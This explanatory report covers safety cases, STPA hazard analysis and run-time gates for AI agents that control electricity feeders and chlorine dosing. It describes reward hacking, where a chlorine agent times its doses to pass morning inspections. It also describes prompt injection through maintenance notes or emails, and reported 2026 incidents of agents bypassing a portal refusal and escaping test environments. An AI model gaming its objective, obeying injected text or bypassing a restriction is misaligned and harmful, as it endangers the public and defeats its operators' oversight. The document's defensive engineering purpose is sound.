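Once a regulator has set the voltage ceiling and the sharing rule, the network company has to show that its agent keeps to both. Test reports alone are not enough, because a reader cannot tell which report supports which claim, or where support is missing. Safety cases once relied almost exclusively on narrative text, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, from the University of York. Long prose can also hide gaps. In the 1990s, engineers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which lays out an argument as a tree. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

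### Goal Structuring Notation

A goal in GSN is a claim that can be true or false, such as "no house rises above 1.05 pu". A strategy explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. At the bottom of each branch, a solution refers to evidence, such as a test report. Context defines what a claim means and where it applies. An assumption is something the writers accept without proof, and a justification gives their reason for a choice. Writers mark a claim as undeveloped if they have not yet supported it.

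Writers can easily leave out the reasoning connecting a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template on AI and cyberattacks in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel attack rested directly on evidence. On the feeder, a log might record that the agent passed 10,000 simulated tests, but the writers would still need to argue that those tests resemble a cloudless Sunday in June when half the street is away.

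Evidence also varies in how direct it is. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, classes the process a team followed and the competence of its staff as indirect evidence. For example, a certificate showing that the programmers were well trained is little evidence about the voltage at the far house.

Even a complete tree does not prove its conclusion. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) explains that GSN follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. The reasons in a GSN argument are "defeasible", meaning that new facts can overturn the conclusion even when the reasons are good.

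### A full argument for the feeder

The argument below concerns the line with three solar owners who each want to export 50 kW. It relies on two safeguards, a run-time gate and a network twin. The gate is a separate check that approves, changes or refuses each action before it reaches the equipment. The twin is a computer model of the line. The test figures and documents in the argument are invented.

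- G1, the top claim: On this feeder, the agent keeps every house between 0.95 and 1.05 pu and lets every solar owner export at least 15 kW.
  - Context: the line as surveyed this spring, with three solar owners; a substation voltage between 1.00 and 1.027 pu; readings and forecasts no more than 15 minutes old.
  - Context: the voltage band comes from the company's licence, and the 15 kW minimum from a published decision of the regulator.
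  - Assumption: every inverter obeys the limit it receives and exchanges no reactive power.
  - Strategy: argue the upper voltage limit, the lower one and the shares separately, then cover the times when the conditions above do not hold.
- G2: No house rises above 1.05 pu.
  - Strategy: rely on the gate, whatever limits the agent proposes.
  - Justification: nobody can read a learned controller line by line.
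  - G2.1: The gate refuses any limits that would take a house above 1.045 pu in the network twin, and sends each owner a limit of 15 kW instead. Evidence: a code review, and a log of 10,000 trial sets of limits, half of them deliberately unsafe.
  - G2.2: The twin's voltages are within 0.005 pu of the real ones. Evidence: a year of meter readings from every house, compared with the twin's predictions.
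- G3: The agent cannot push a house below 0.95 pu.
  - Strategy: export only raises the voltage on this line, so the lowest voltage occurs when nobody exports.
  - Evidence: a power-flow study of the highest winter demand with all the panels off.
- G4: The agent shares the export fairly, as the regulator has defined it.
  - G4.1: A minimum of 15 kW each is always possible. Evidence: a calculation from the cable data.
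  - G4.2: The gate refuses any limit below 15 kW. Evidence: the same log of trial limits.
  - G4.3: Subject to that minimum, each owner's limit stays within 5% of the share under proportional fairness. Evidence: a replay of last year's data, with monthly totals for each owner.
- G5: When one of the stated conditions fails, the line returns to a safe state.
  - Strategy: use a fallback controller, here a fixed cap of 8 kW that each inverter stores and applies by itself.
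  - Evidence: a calculation for substation voltages up to 1.04 pu, and the record of a trial in which engineers cut the communications link.

The safety case needs a condition on the substation voltage only because it makes a claim about sharing as well as voltage. If each owner exports 15 kW, the voltage at the far house rises by 0.0002 × (15 + 30 + 45), which is 0.018 pu. The gate allows at most 1.045 pu, so the substation voltage can be at most 1.027 pu. Above that, the company cannot keep both promises, however good the agent is.

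The margin for errors in the twin also reduces the power the owners are allocated. With the substation at 1.02 pu and the full 0.03 pu of room, proportional fairness gives them 50, 25 and 16.7 kW. A margin of 0.005 pu leaves 0.025 pu of room, which would give them 41.7, 20.8 and 13.9 kW and put the far owner below the 15 kW minimum. Raising the far owner to 15 kW leaves 40 and 20 kW for the others. The total drops from 91.7 to 75 kW, so a more accurate twin would benefit the owners considerably.

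The fallback cap of 8 kW each raises the voltage at the far house by 0.0096 pu, which is safe up to a substation voltage of 1.04 pu, but the cap is barely half the guaranteed minimum. The regulator therefore has to agree beforehand that the guarantee lapses when the fallback is in use, and the company should report how often this happens. If the substation is above 1.027 pu on most sunny afternoons, the top claim could be true but of little use to the owners.

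### Doubts and defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that building a safety case invites confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

One reply is to write the doubts into the argument as defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false or its support may fail, and the claim is not established until someone has answered it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which maintains the GSN standard, now provides for this kind of challenge. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) includes "Dialectic" among the changes.

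Defeaters can attack an argument at different points. On the feeder, they might include these:

- The claim itself is false. A meter at the far house read 1.056 pu one afternoon in June.
- The evidence is weak. The year of readings that engineers compared with the twin had a wet summer, and so contains few hours of strong export.
- The evidence is sound but the conclusion does not follow. If the far owner's inverter ignores its 15 kW limit and exports 50 kW, the voltage can reach 1.066 pu while the gate and the twin both work perfectly.

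Because of the June reading, the company must withdraw the claim until it has found the cause. It can answer the doubt about the wet summer with more data or a wider margin. The inverter that doesn't follow commands contradicts an assumption, which GSN lets writers state without evidence. The company could turn the assumption into a claim and test every inverter, or set the inverters to disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high.

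It is hard to say how much confidence should remain after all this. The feeder argument has seven claims that rest directly on evidence. If each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right would be about 70%. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a simpler measure, the number of doubts answered out of the number identified. This avoids made-up probabilities, but it gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight and leaves out doubts nobody thought of.

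Defeaters only partly answer Leveson's criticism, because a team that wants approval can choose to list only the doubts it already knows how to answer. It is probably better to have people who gain nothing if the agent goes into service list the doubts, and to let them see the raw data as well as the finished argument.

### How much risk is acceptable

No set of answers brings the risk to zero, so the case also has to show that the remaining risk, which safety engineers call the residual risk, is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues set out the usual order of work. The company first tries to eliminate the hazard, then reduces its likelihood or severity, and finally records the residual risk. Whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it. On the feeder, a thicker cable could eliminate the voltage problem, while the run-time gate only makes a breach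 less likely.

In Britain, a company must keep reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so a measure that costs slightly more than its estimated benefit would still be required. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a member of the public should not normally have to tolerate a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and treats a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

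Suppose that a wrong network map would cause a dangerous overvoltage once in 20 years, and that the company values the average harm from each event at £30,000, mostly because of the small chance of a house fire. The expected harm is £1,500 a year. An independent voltage sensor at the far house costs £400 a year and would prevent nine in ten of these events, a benefit of £1,350 a year, so the company has to install it. Sensors at every other house would cost another £6,000 a year and prevent half of the remaining events, a benefit of £75 a year. Because that cost is 80 times the benefit, the company can reasonably decide not to install them.

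The weak point is the estimate of "once in 20 years". An engineer can often estimate how frequently a breaker fails from the records of thousands of similar breakers, but a new learned controller has no such record. The company should therefore repeat the calculation assuming much more frequent events. At one event every two years, the extra sensors would bring a benefit of £750 and cost eight times that, which makes the decision much less obvious.

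### Learned components and whole systems

GSN does not specify which claims a safety case for an AI agent needs. Researchers at York have published several methods for choosing these claims at different levels.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from 2021, covers a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. The method's main benefit is that it ties a component's accuracy to a hazard. On the feeder, a demand forecast that is 8 kW too high for the far house uses up almost the whole margin of 0.005 pu, since each kilowatt there changes the voltage by 0.0006 pu. "Never more than 8 kW too high at the far house" is therefore a more useful requirement than "95% accurate", even before the company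 allows for other errors.

AMLAS suits the forecast because engineers can train it on past examples with known answers. It suits the controller less well. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that AMLAS covers this kind of supervised learning and does not directly apply to reinforcement learning. Engineers have no list of correct export limits to check the feeder agent against, and mistakes in the simulator or the reward can teach it the wrong behaviour. The paper adapts AMLAS into an iterative process, AMLAS-RL, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. Managing exports from a street of houses is quite a different task, but its safety case also has to argue for both the reward and the simulator.

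SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), from 2022, covers the whole system. Engineers start with the operating context and use established hazard-analysis methods to find the hazardous situations that could arise there. They then define requirements for safe operation and carry them into the design. SACE also requires an argument about what happens when the system leaves its intended context. In the feeder case, this is the claim about the 8 kW fallback, which an assessment of the learned controller alone could easily miss.

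### Bringing justice and autonomy into the argument

Fair sharing has no obvious equivalent of ALARP, but the company can use a different test, from the pattern by Porter and colleagues. Its top claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable for the system's purpose and setting. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

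Four principles support this claim. Beneficence requires that the system benefit the people it affects, non-maleficence that it cause no unjustified harm, and respect for autonomy that it leave people enough control over their own lives. For each of these three principles, the company fills in a table showing which groups gain, which bear the remaining risk and whose control is reduced. The fourth principle, justice, applies to all the tables together, and its claim sits directly beneath the top claim. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the rest, since nobody can assess the tables without enough information about the system and the decisions behind it.

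The justice claim has three parts. The company must first remove unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit. It must then check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts until they reach a distribution they can all accept. Porter and colleagues take this procedure, reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls.

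On the feeder, the rule that maximises total export fails the check on roles, even though every voltage is legal. The far owner gets none of the export income but still bears the risk of overvoltage, because the voltage at the far house rises to 1.05 pu, as high as anywhere on the line. A tenant without panels at the far end may be in the same position. The company would have to show that the tenant benefits in some other way, perhaps through a lower bill, or pay compensation. An argument that covered only sharing among solar owners would omit the tenant.

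The autonomy claim covers two kinds of control. The first concerns people's reasoning. The system should not deceive or unduly steer them, it should respond to facts they would accept as relevant, and they should be able to give informed consent. An inverter owner might accept a limit that depends on voltage but not one that depends on how often the owner complains. The second is physical control, such as being able to stop a malfunctioning system. On the feeder, an owner should be able to switch an inverter off but not to override its limit and raise the neighbours' voltage. Trusted regulators may consent on people's behalf where individual consent is not feasible, as will normally be the case for a shared cable.

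Critics of AI ethics say that principles like these are too abstract to guide anyone and that no one enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that their pattern defines the contested terms, includes a place to argue about trade-offs, and can inform regulatory approval. This is a fair reply to the complaint about abstractness, but only a regulator can deal with the lack of enforcement. Their own example, a hypothetical robot taxi service, leaves the hardest step largely to the participants. On a real feeder, a near owner could reject every rule except the maximum total and call the objection reasonable. Porter and colleagues warn against letting vocal, wealthy and self-interested parties dominate, but the regulator would still have to resolve the deadlock.

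The BIG argument combines these methods. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as balanced because it treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, integrated because it connects the social and technical arguments, and grounded because it keeps established safety practice, such as attention to context. The ethics pattern sits at the top, SACE covers the system, and AMLAS covers the system's learned parts. The main benefit is that an engineer can trace a decision through all the levels. For instance, if the regulator raised the guaranteed minimum from 15 to 20 kW, the highest permitted substation voltage would drop from 1.027 to 1.021 pu, and the company would have to rerun its tests for the new range.

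### Cases that exist only on paper

A company can follow all these methods and still produce a useless safety case. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's recently prepared safety case should have revealed the danger but did not. The people who prepared it widely assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the work became a paper exercise. Haddon-Cave also worried about goal-based notation, because a tree that begins with "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can lead people to assume what they are supposed to show.

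Among other things, he recommended making the documents shorter and more readable and renaming them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They propose to address "paper safety" by building the argument on continuous risk management, with a hazard log that records each danger and who has to deal with it.

A new name would probably not have changed much. It is more useful to check whether writing the case changed the system. For the feeder, writing the case should have led at least to the limit on substation voltage and the inverter tests. If the company finishes its case without changing a setting, a test or a claim, a reviewer has good reason to suspect that somebody wrote the conclusion first.

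### What frontier-AI developers have borrowed

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted safety cases, and their version matters to a network company that wants to buy a language model to run its feeder. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an influential early proposal, lists sixteen arguments a developer might use. It rates each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for much more powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three.

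Feakins and colleagues object more to how little such arguments keep of the original method than to their weakness. Developers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power, but that justification fails if they leave out the hazard analysis and design decisions behind the record. Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because the method developed under regulators who set goals and left operators to show how they met them. They oppose a separate "pretraining safety case" too, because decisions early in development affect everything that follows. None of the frontier safety-case work they list had gone through formal peer review.

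The criticism about missing design evidence is convincing, even if nobody can specify a general-purpose model in advance as engineers specify a valve. Feakins and colleagues accept that these systems are new and that many numerical methods will struggle with them, but they think hazard logs and records of residual risk would still transfer. They are not neutral, since Habli helped to write the critique as well as the ethics pattern and the BIG argument. Their treatment of catastrophe is less convincing. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem of a tiny chance of an infinitely severe harm, but if the harm is infinite, no finite cost could be disproportionate to reducing that chance.

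Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects the safety case format. He argues that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development. Both sides want this evidence, so they seem closer than their stances on safety cases suggest. However, Greenblatt and Leveson both worry about arguing towards a fixed conclusion, and better evidence alone does not remove that worry.

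The network company cannot see how the supplier trained the model. It can quote the supplier's tests, but its voltage claim should not depend on them. This is another reason to base that claim on a gate the company controls.

In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried to adapt the method to these conditions in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They give three reasons why older practice is not enough: developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model outside the system owner's control. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and supply templates for combining them. A claim may assert a property, set a constraint or concern a capability. Evidence may come from sources such as tests, formal proofs, expert judgement and records of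 use.

They add four reusable patterns for discovering risks through evaluation, comparing a system with a baseline when there is no right answer, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. Using the comparison pattern, the company could argue that the feeder's agent is no worse than the old fixed export cap. But Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have formally certified the baseline. An unfair cap would also be a poor standard for judging whether the agent is fair.

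Lee and colleagues applied their approach to one real case, an AI system for evaluating government tenders. This can show that people are able to fill in the templates, but not that the finished case would catch more hazards than an ordinary one. Unlike an agent that controls infrastructure, a tender system also does not move physical equipment within minutes. A stronger test would give two teams the same feeder with several deliberate faults, have only one team use the templates, and count the faults each team finds.

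## How an agent can cause harm

A safety case can only address hazards that someone has identified, so engineers need a way to find hazards before they build the argument. Many established methods start with a broken part and trace the events that follow. These methods are poorly suited to learned controllers because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. For example, no part has broken when the feeder agent allocates nothing to the far owner.

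In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a controller in this method can be a person, a team, a program or a language-model agent, so engineers can analyse an agent and its supervisors together.

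### An agent that doses chlorine

Water companies add chlorine to drinking water to kill microbes. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a way to develop neural networks that use measurements of concentration and flow to control chlorine injections. It calls human control "practically infeasible" because the pipe networks and the chemistry are so complex. That is hard to accept for a single treatment works, since operators have dosed chlorine with simple equipment for about a century, but more plausible for a large network with many injection points.

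Suppose that an agent sets the dose at one works, and that the water at every tap must contain between 0.2 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L). The chlorine still present in the water is the residual. It decays on the way to the tap, roughly as

$$C_{\text{tap}}=C_{\text{works}}\times 2^{-t/h},$$

where $t$ is the travel time and $h$ is the time in which half the chlorine disappears. If $h$ is 6 hours and the farthest tap is 12 hours away, the water has to leave the works with at least 0.8 mg/L. These figures are illustrative.

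The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas (2018), divides the analysis into four steps. Engineers start by identifying the losses, which are anything of value that the people concerned are unwilling to lose. For the water works, these include people's health and a continuous supply. *E-LENS* (2025) also lists loss of fairness as a possible loss. A network company could therefore record "an owner is denied a fair share of the export" in the same analysis as "a house fire". This makes STPA a better fit for the feeder than methods designed only for accidents.

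The engineers then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "Water leaves the works with less than 0.8 mg/L of chlorine" is a hazard. Heavy rain is not a hazard because the company cannot control it, and a broken dosing pump is not one because it is a cause of the hazard. The engineers leave causes off the list at this stage so that they don't concentrate on the first one that comes to mind. They then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "Water must leave the works with at least 0.8 mg/L of chlorine".

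### Who controls what

In the second step, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. At the water works, the regulator is at the top, followed by the company's managers, the operator on duty, the agent and the dosing pump. Commands go down the diagram and information comes back up. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the current state of the process.

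The diagram alone can expose a flaw. For example, if the agent receives readings only from a sensor at the works, it has no direct information about the water at the farthest tap. The engineers also must not assume that anyone obeys a command, because the analysis includes what happens when a command has no effect.

A water contamination accident shows why the diagram has to include people. Leveson, Daouk and colleagues (2003), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering*, analysed what happened in Walkerton, a small Canadian town, in May 2000. Heavy rain carried bacteria from manure into a well. For three days, the foreman checked the well but didn't take the required daily measurement of the chlorine residual. The manager also ran a second well without chlorination for four days. On 17 May, a laboratory told him that samples contained *E. coli*, but he assured health officials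 that the water was fine, and they told the public the same. On 21 May, the health unit advised people to boil their water. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

Leveson and colleagues say that every controller needs a goal, the ability to act, a model of the process and information about its state. In Walkerton, the health officials had the goal and could warn the public, but they had false information. A chlorine meter that shut the well automatically would probably have prevented much of the harm without any AI. If a company installs an agent instead, the analysis has to cover both the agent's reports to people and its commands to the pump.

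### Unsafe actions and the limits they yield

The third step is to take each command a controller can give and work out when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Unsafe action by the chlorine agent | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Contamination is using up the chlorine, and the agent does not raise the dose. | The agent must raise the dose whenever the residual leaving the works would otherwise fall below 0.8 mg/L. |
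| Given wrongly | The agent raises the dose when the residual is already near 4 mg/L, or raises it too little during contamination. | The agent must not set a dose that would take the residual leaving the works outside 0.8 to 4 mg/L. |
| Mistimed | The agent raises the dose after contaminated water has entered the mains. | The agent must raise the dose within 30 minutes, before the affected water leaves the treatment tank. |
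| Wrong duration | The agent ends the extra dose while contamination continues, or keeps it after the source is clean. | The agent must keep the extra dose until the source water tests clean, and then end it within 30 minutes. |

Every entry includes the conditions that make the action unsafe. "The agent raises the dose" is not a useful entry by itself, because raising the dose is sometimes right. The conditions have to describe the actual state of the water, not what the agent believes it to be. A mistaken belief is a cause of the unsafe action, so it belongs in the fourth step.

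A correct chlorine dose can become harmful if the agent continues it for too long. Suppose contamination uses up 2 mg/L of chlorine, so the agent adds 5 mg/L to leave a residual of 3 mg/L. If the agent keeps adding 5 mg/L after the source is clean, the residual rises to 5 mg/L, which is above the maximum. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* warns that errors of timing and duration could be particularly hard to handle when an AI system works much faster than the people supervising it.

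The limits need different safeguards. A run-time gate can block a dose that is too high, but it cannot help if the agent sends no command. The company therefore also needs a timer or a simple controller that acts when the agent does not. An engineer who looked only for bad commands could easily overlook this need.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, the four types are provably complete, but an engineer can still miss cases within them. An engineer who never thinks of a burst main, for example, will leave it out of all four rows, so the method depends on people who know the works well.

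### Tracing the causes

In the last step, the engineers work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. A controller may break, follow a faulty rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller, or have an incorrect model of the process. Even when the agent's command is correct, the hazard can arise if the pump never receives it or cannot carry it out.

A common mistake is for the agent to assume that its previous command worked. If the chlorine tank is empty and no sensor measures the flow from it, the agent can order a higher dose, record the water as treated and move on. A flow meter on the chlorine line would show that no chlorine is flowing, so the analysis leads directly to a design change.

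In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, whose rules nobody can read. They divide the task into phases, test the controller in each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and wind, and use the failures to change the training. They acknowledge that this may miss some dangerous scenarios. A water company could test its agent the same way in heavy rain, in hot weather and at night, when water moves slowly through the pipes.

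### Causes particular to learned agents

A learned agent's behaviour depends on the conditions it was trained in. Suppose the chlorine agent was trained on winter data and learned to send out water with 1 mg/L of chlorine, which leaves 0.25 mg/L at the farthest tap. Chlorine decays faster in warm water. If it halves every 4 hours in summer and the agent still sends out water with 1 mg/L, as it learned to do, the water reaches the farthest tap with only 0.125 mg/L, well below the minimum.

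Senczyszyn and colleagues measured this kind of failure in a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around an obstacle:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The researchers concluded that the training had included too little disturbance, and that the drone was safe in conditions close to those in training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The second conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because they ran the windless test only 20 times. All 20 runs succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A failure rate of even 1% would be unacceptable in an agent that controls chlorine dosing.

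Training data that was right at the start can also become outdated, which is known as drift. CISA lists changes to the production process as one cause. On the feeder, an agent might learn that the far household charges an electric car at midday. If the household sells the car, the demand forecast could be 7 kW too high, enough to use up most of the gate's safety margin. The agent would have passed every test before it went into service, so only monitoring after that can catch the change.

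False sensor data misleads fixed-rule controllers too. Leveson and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost because its software interpreted sensor noise as a sign that it had landed. If the residual sensor at the water works sticks at 0.9 mg/L, an agent that aims for 1 mg/L and raises the dose after every low reading will keep raising it until the pump reaches its maximum, which could be dangerous. An accurate sensor can also mislead, as when the residual is fine at the works but gone by the farthest tap. Learned agents add another difficulty, because nobody can read how they weigh one sensor against another. The checks on the agent's actions also have to allow for an attacker falsifying readings.

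Agents based on language models have an additional weakness because they receive instructions and information as the same kind of text. The model might treat a sentence in a maintenance report, an email or a web page as an order. Text that should only carry information up the control structure then acts as a command. Security engineers call this prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the risks of AI in OT. A language model can also invent a plausible sensor reading. CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A small learned controller that accepts only numbers is not exposed to hidden instructions, which is a good reason to prefer one where it can do the job.

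### Many agents and many sites

Agents that work well separately can cause trouble together. Suppose that several feeders share a transformer with 40 kW of spare capacity, and each feeder has its own agent. Every 15 minutes, each agent changes its export limits by a fraction $s$ of the spare capacity, and the owners use all they are allowed. If there are $n$ agents and the spare capacity is $g_t$ at step $t$, then

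$$g_{t+1}=(1-ns)\,g_t.$$

With one agent and $s=1$, the transformer is exactly full after one step, so a test of that agent alone would show perfect performance. With two such agents, each adds 40 kW, which overloads the transformer by 40 kW. Each then subtracts 40 kW, and the cycle repeats every half hour. With three agents, the swings double at each step until the panels reach their maximum output.

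The swings die out only if $ns$ is less than 2. The company could choose $s=0.3$, which works well for three agents. But if it later connected four more feeders to the same transformer, $ns$ would be 2.1 and the swings would grow again, even with the original agents unchanged. Leveson and colleagues warn that uncoordinated actions are especially likely to cause accidents where controllers' responsibilities overlap. The feeders' safety case therefore has to state how many agents share the transformer.

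A company that installs the same model at many sites also risks having them all fail at once. Suppose it runs agents on 1,000 feeders, and each feeder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one feeder fails each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more feeders fail on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, all 1,000 feeders fail together about once every three years.

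This is a common-cause failure, in which several things fail at once because they depend on the same faulty part. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the consequences are very different. If 1,000 lines were each exporting 75 kW on a sunny afternoon and a bad update set every limit to zero, 75 MW of generation would disappear within minutes. The company would also need enough staff to restore all the lines. Different models would not help if they all relied on the same weather forecast or the same faulty network map. A safety case for one feeder does not cover this risk, so the company also needs an argument for the whole fleet.

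### When the objective is wrong

An agent can fail even with accurate sensors and familiar conditions if its objective does not match its purpose. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that the reward function implicitly defines all of a learned controller's objectives, including safety. If the designer forgets to account for a danger in that function, training gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

Suppose the water company rewards its chlorine agent for passing inspections and for using less chlorine. Inspectors test the farthest tap at nine every morning, and water takes 12 hours to get there from the works. The agent can therefore send out water with 0.8 mg/L of chlorine for two hours around nine each evening and 0.4 mg/L the rest of the time. Every sample contains 0.2 mg/L and passes, and chlorine use is 46% lower than with a constant 0.8 mg/L, so the agent scores very well. But for 22 hours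 a day, the people at the end of the line get water with half the required chlorine.

The agent can learn this pattern without a concept of an inspection. During training, it received a higher score when it happened to follow the pattern, so the pattern became more common. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

In Kody and colleagues' wildfire study, the gap rule tripled the outages on a simulated power grid. The program was an optimiser, not a learned agent, so the problem does not depend on machine learning, although learning makes it harder to spot.

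The drone experiment shows a milder version of the problem. In the windless test, all 20 flights counted as successes because the drone reached the other side, but some came closer to obstacles than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues then added a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether the retrained drone kept its distance. They also reported the success rate as the main result for every wind speed, so a reader who saw only the table of those rates would not learn about the near misses.

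For each loss listed in the first step of STPA, the engineers can check whether the agent's score would fall if that loss occurred. In the chlorine example, this check would reveal the mistake before training starts, because people could become ill in the afternoon without any effect on the score. A hard limit of 0.8 mg/L on all water leaving the works would also prevent the agent from exploiting this mistake, because the limit applies at every hour.

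### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In 2026, some general-purpose agents pursued tasks beyond what their users had authorised. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, denied an OpenAI agent's request in June, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and government spending. The portal held aggregated statistics, and officials did not believe the agent had reached any personal medical information.

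OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company learned of the activity in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

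Other agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and compromised several companies. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER magazine that infrastructure operators should treat these incidents as near misses. He describes the attacks as side effects of attempts to reach another goal. Siemens Energy supplies the energy industry, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. He is mainly concerned that outside agents could attack infrastructure, which is a different problem from an operator's own agent exceeding its authority.

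None of these agents controlled a pump or a power line, so an operator cannot use the incidents to estimate how often a control-room agent would misbehave. Any estimate of the rate would also require the number of similar tasks the agents completed without incident, which nobody has published. The agents could use computers and networks in ways that a small learned controller cannot. A controller that outputs only three export limits may choose bad limits, but it cannot open a file on another system.

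The incidents matter much more for a language-model agent with access to software tools and a network. In the Medicare case, a refusal did not end the attempt. If a gate refuses an agent's export limits, the company should not assume that the agent will stop just because its instructions tell it to. The agent should have no password, tool or network connection that lets it bypass the gate and reach the inverters.

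The company also has to be able to detect a breach itself. At least 72 days passed between the Medicare breach and the first notification to the government. In that time, an agent that updates a feeder every 15 minutes would send more than 6,900 sets of limits.

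## Limits enforced while the agent runs

An agent may have learned the wrong rule, read a faulty sensor or followed an attacker's note, but it can harm a network only through commands that reach the equipment. A company can therefore put a check between the agent and the equipment. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a check does not depend on how the controller works, so nobody has to verify the check again when a supplier updates the model. The paper adds that the check should increase confidence in a controller, not be the only reason for it.

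Run-time checks are meant to fill the gap that testing alone leaves. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), no amount of design, testing and verification can guarantee that a learned controller will encounter only the conditions its designers expected. Run-time checks also apply to every action, unlike a limit on average cost, which allows rare breaches.

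### Switching to a trusted controller

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler, verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between the two. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the classic version, in which the monitor switches to the fallback if the plant could leave its safe region before the next check.

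Suppose an agent runs the pump that fills a water tower. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which sets test problems for control software, gives such a tower two limits: it must not overflow, and it must keep a reserve for emergencies such as firefighting. In this example, the tank has a floor area of 100 m² and a depth of 5 m, with the bottom 2 m kept as the reserve. Customers draw 120 m³ an hour, so the level falls by 1.2 m an hour when the pump is off. The agent tends to switch the pump off when electricity is expensive.

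The fallback runs the pump at its full 150 m³ an hour. If the pump takes 30 minutes to start and the monitor checks every 5 minutes, the level can fall by 0.1 m before the switch and another 0.6 m after it, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 2.7 m. At 2.4 m, the tank would still be within its limits, but the pump could not start in time to prevent a breach. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this difference between an allowed state and a safe one with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour.

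The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If the agent regained control as soon as the level passed 2.7 m, it might stop the pump at once. Control could then pass back and forth between the agent and the fallback, and the repeated starts would wear out the pump's motor. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until the plant meets a separate condition, such as a level of 4 m.

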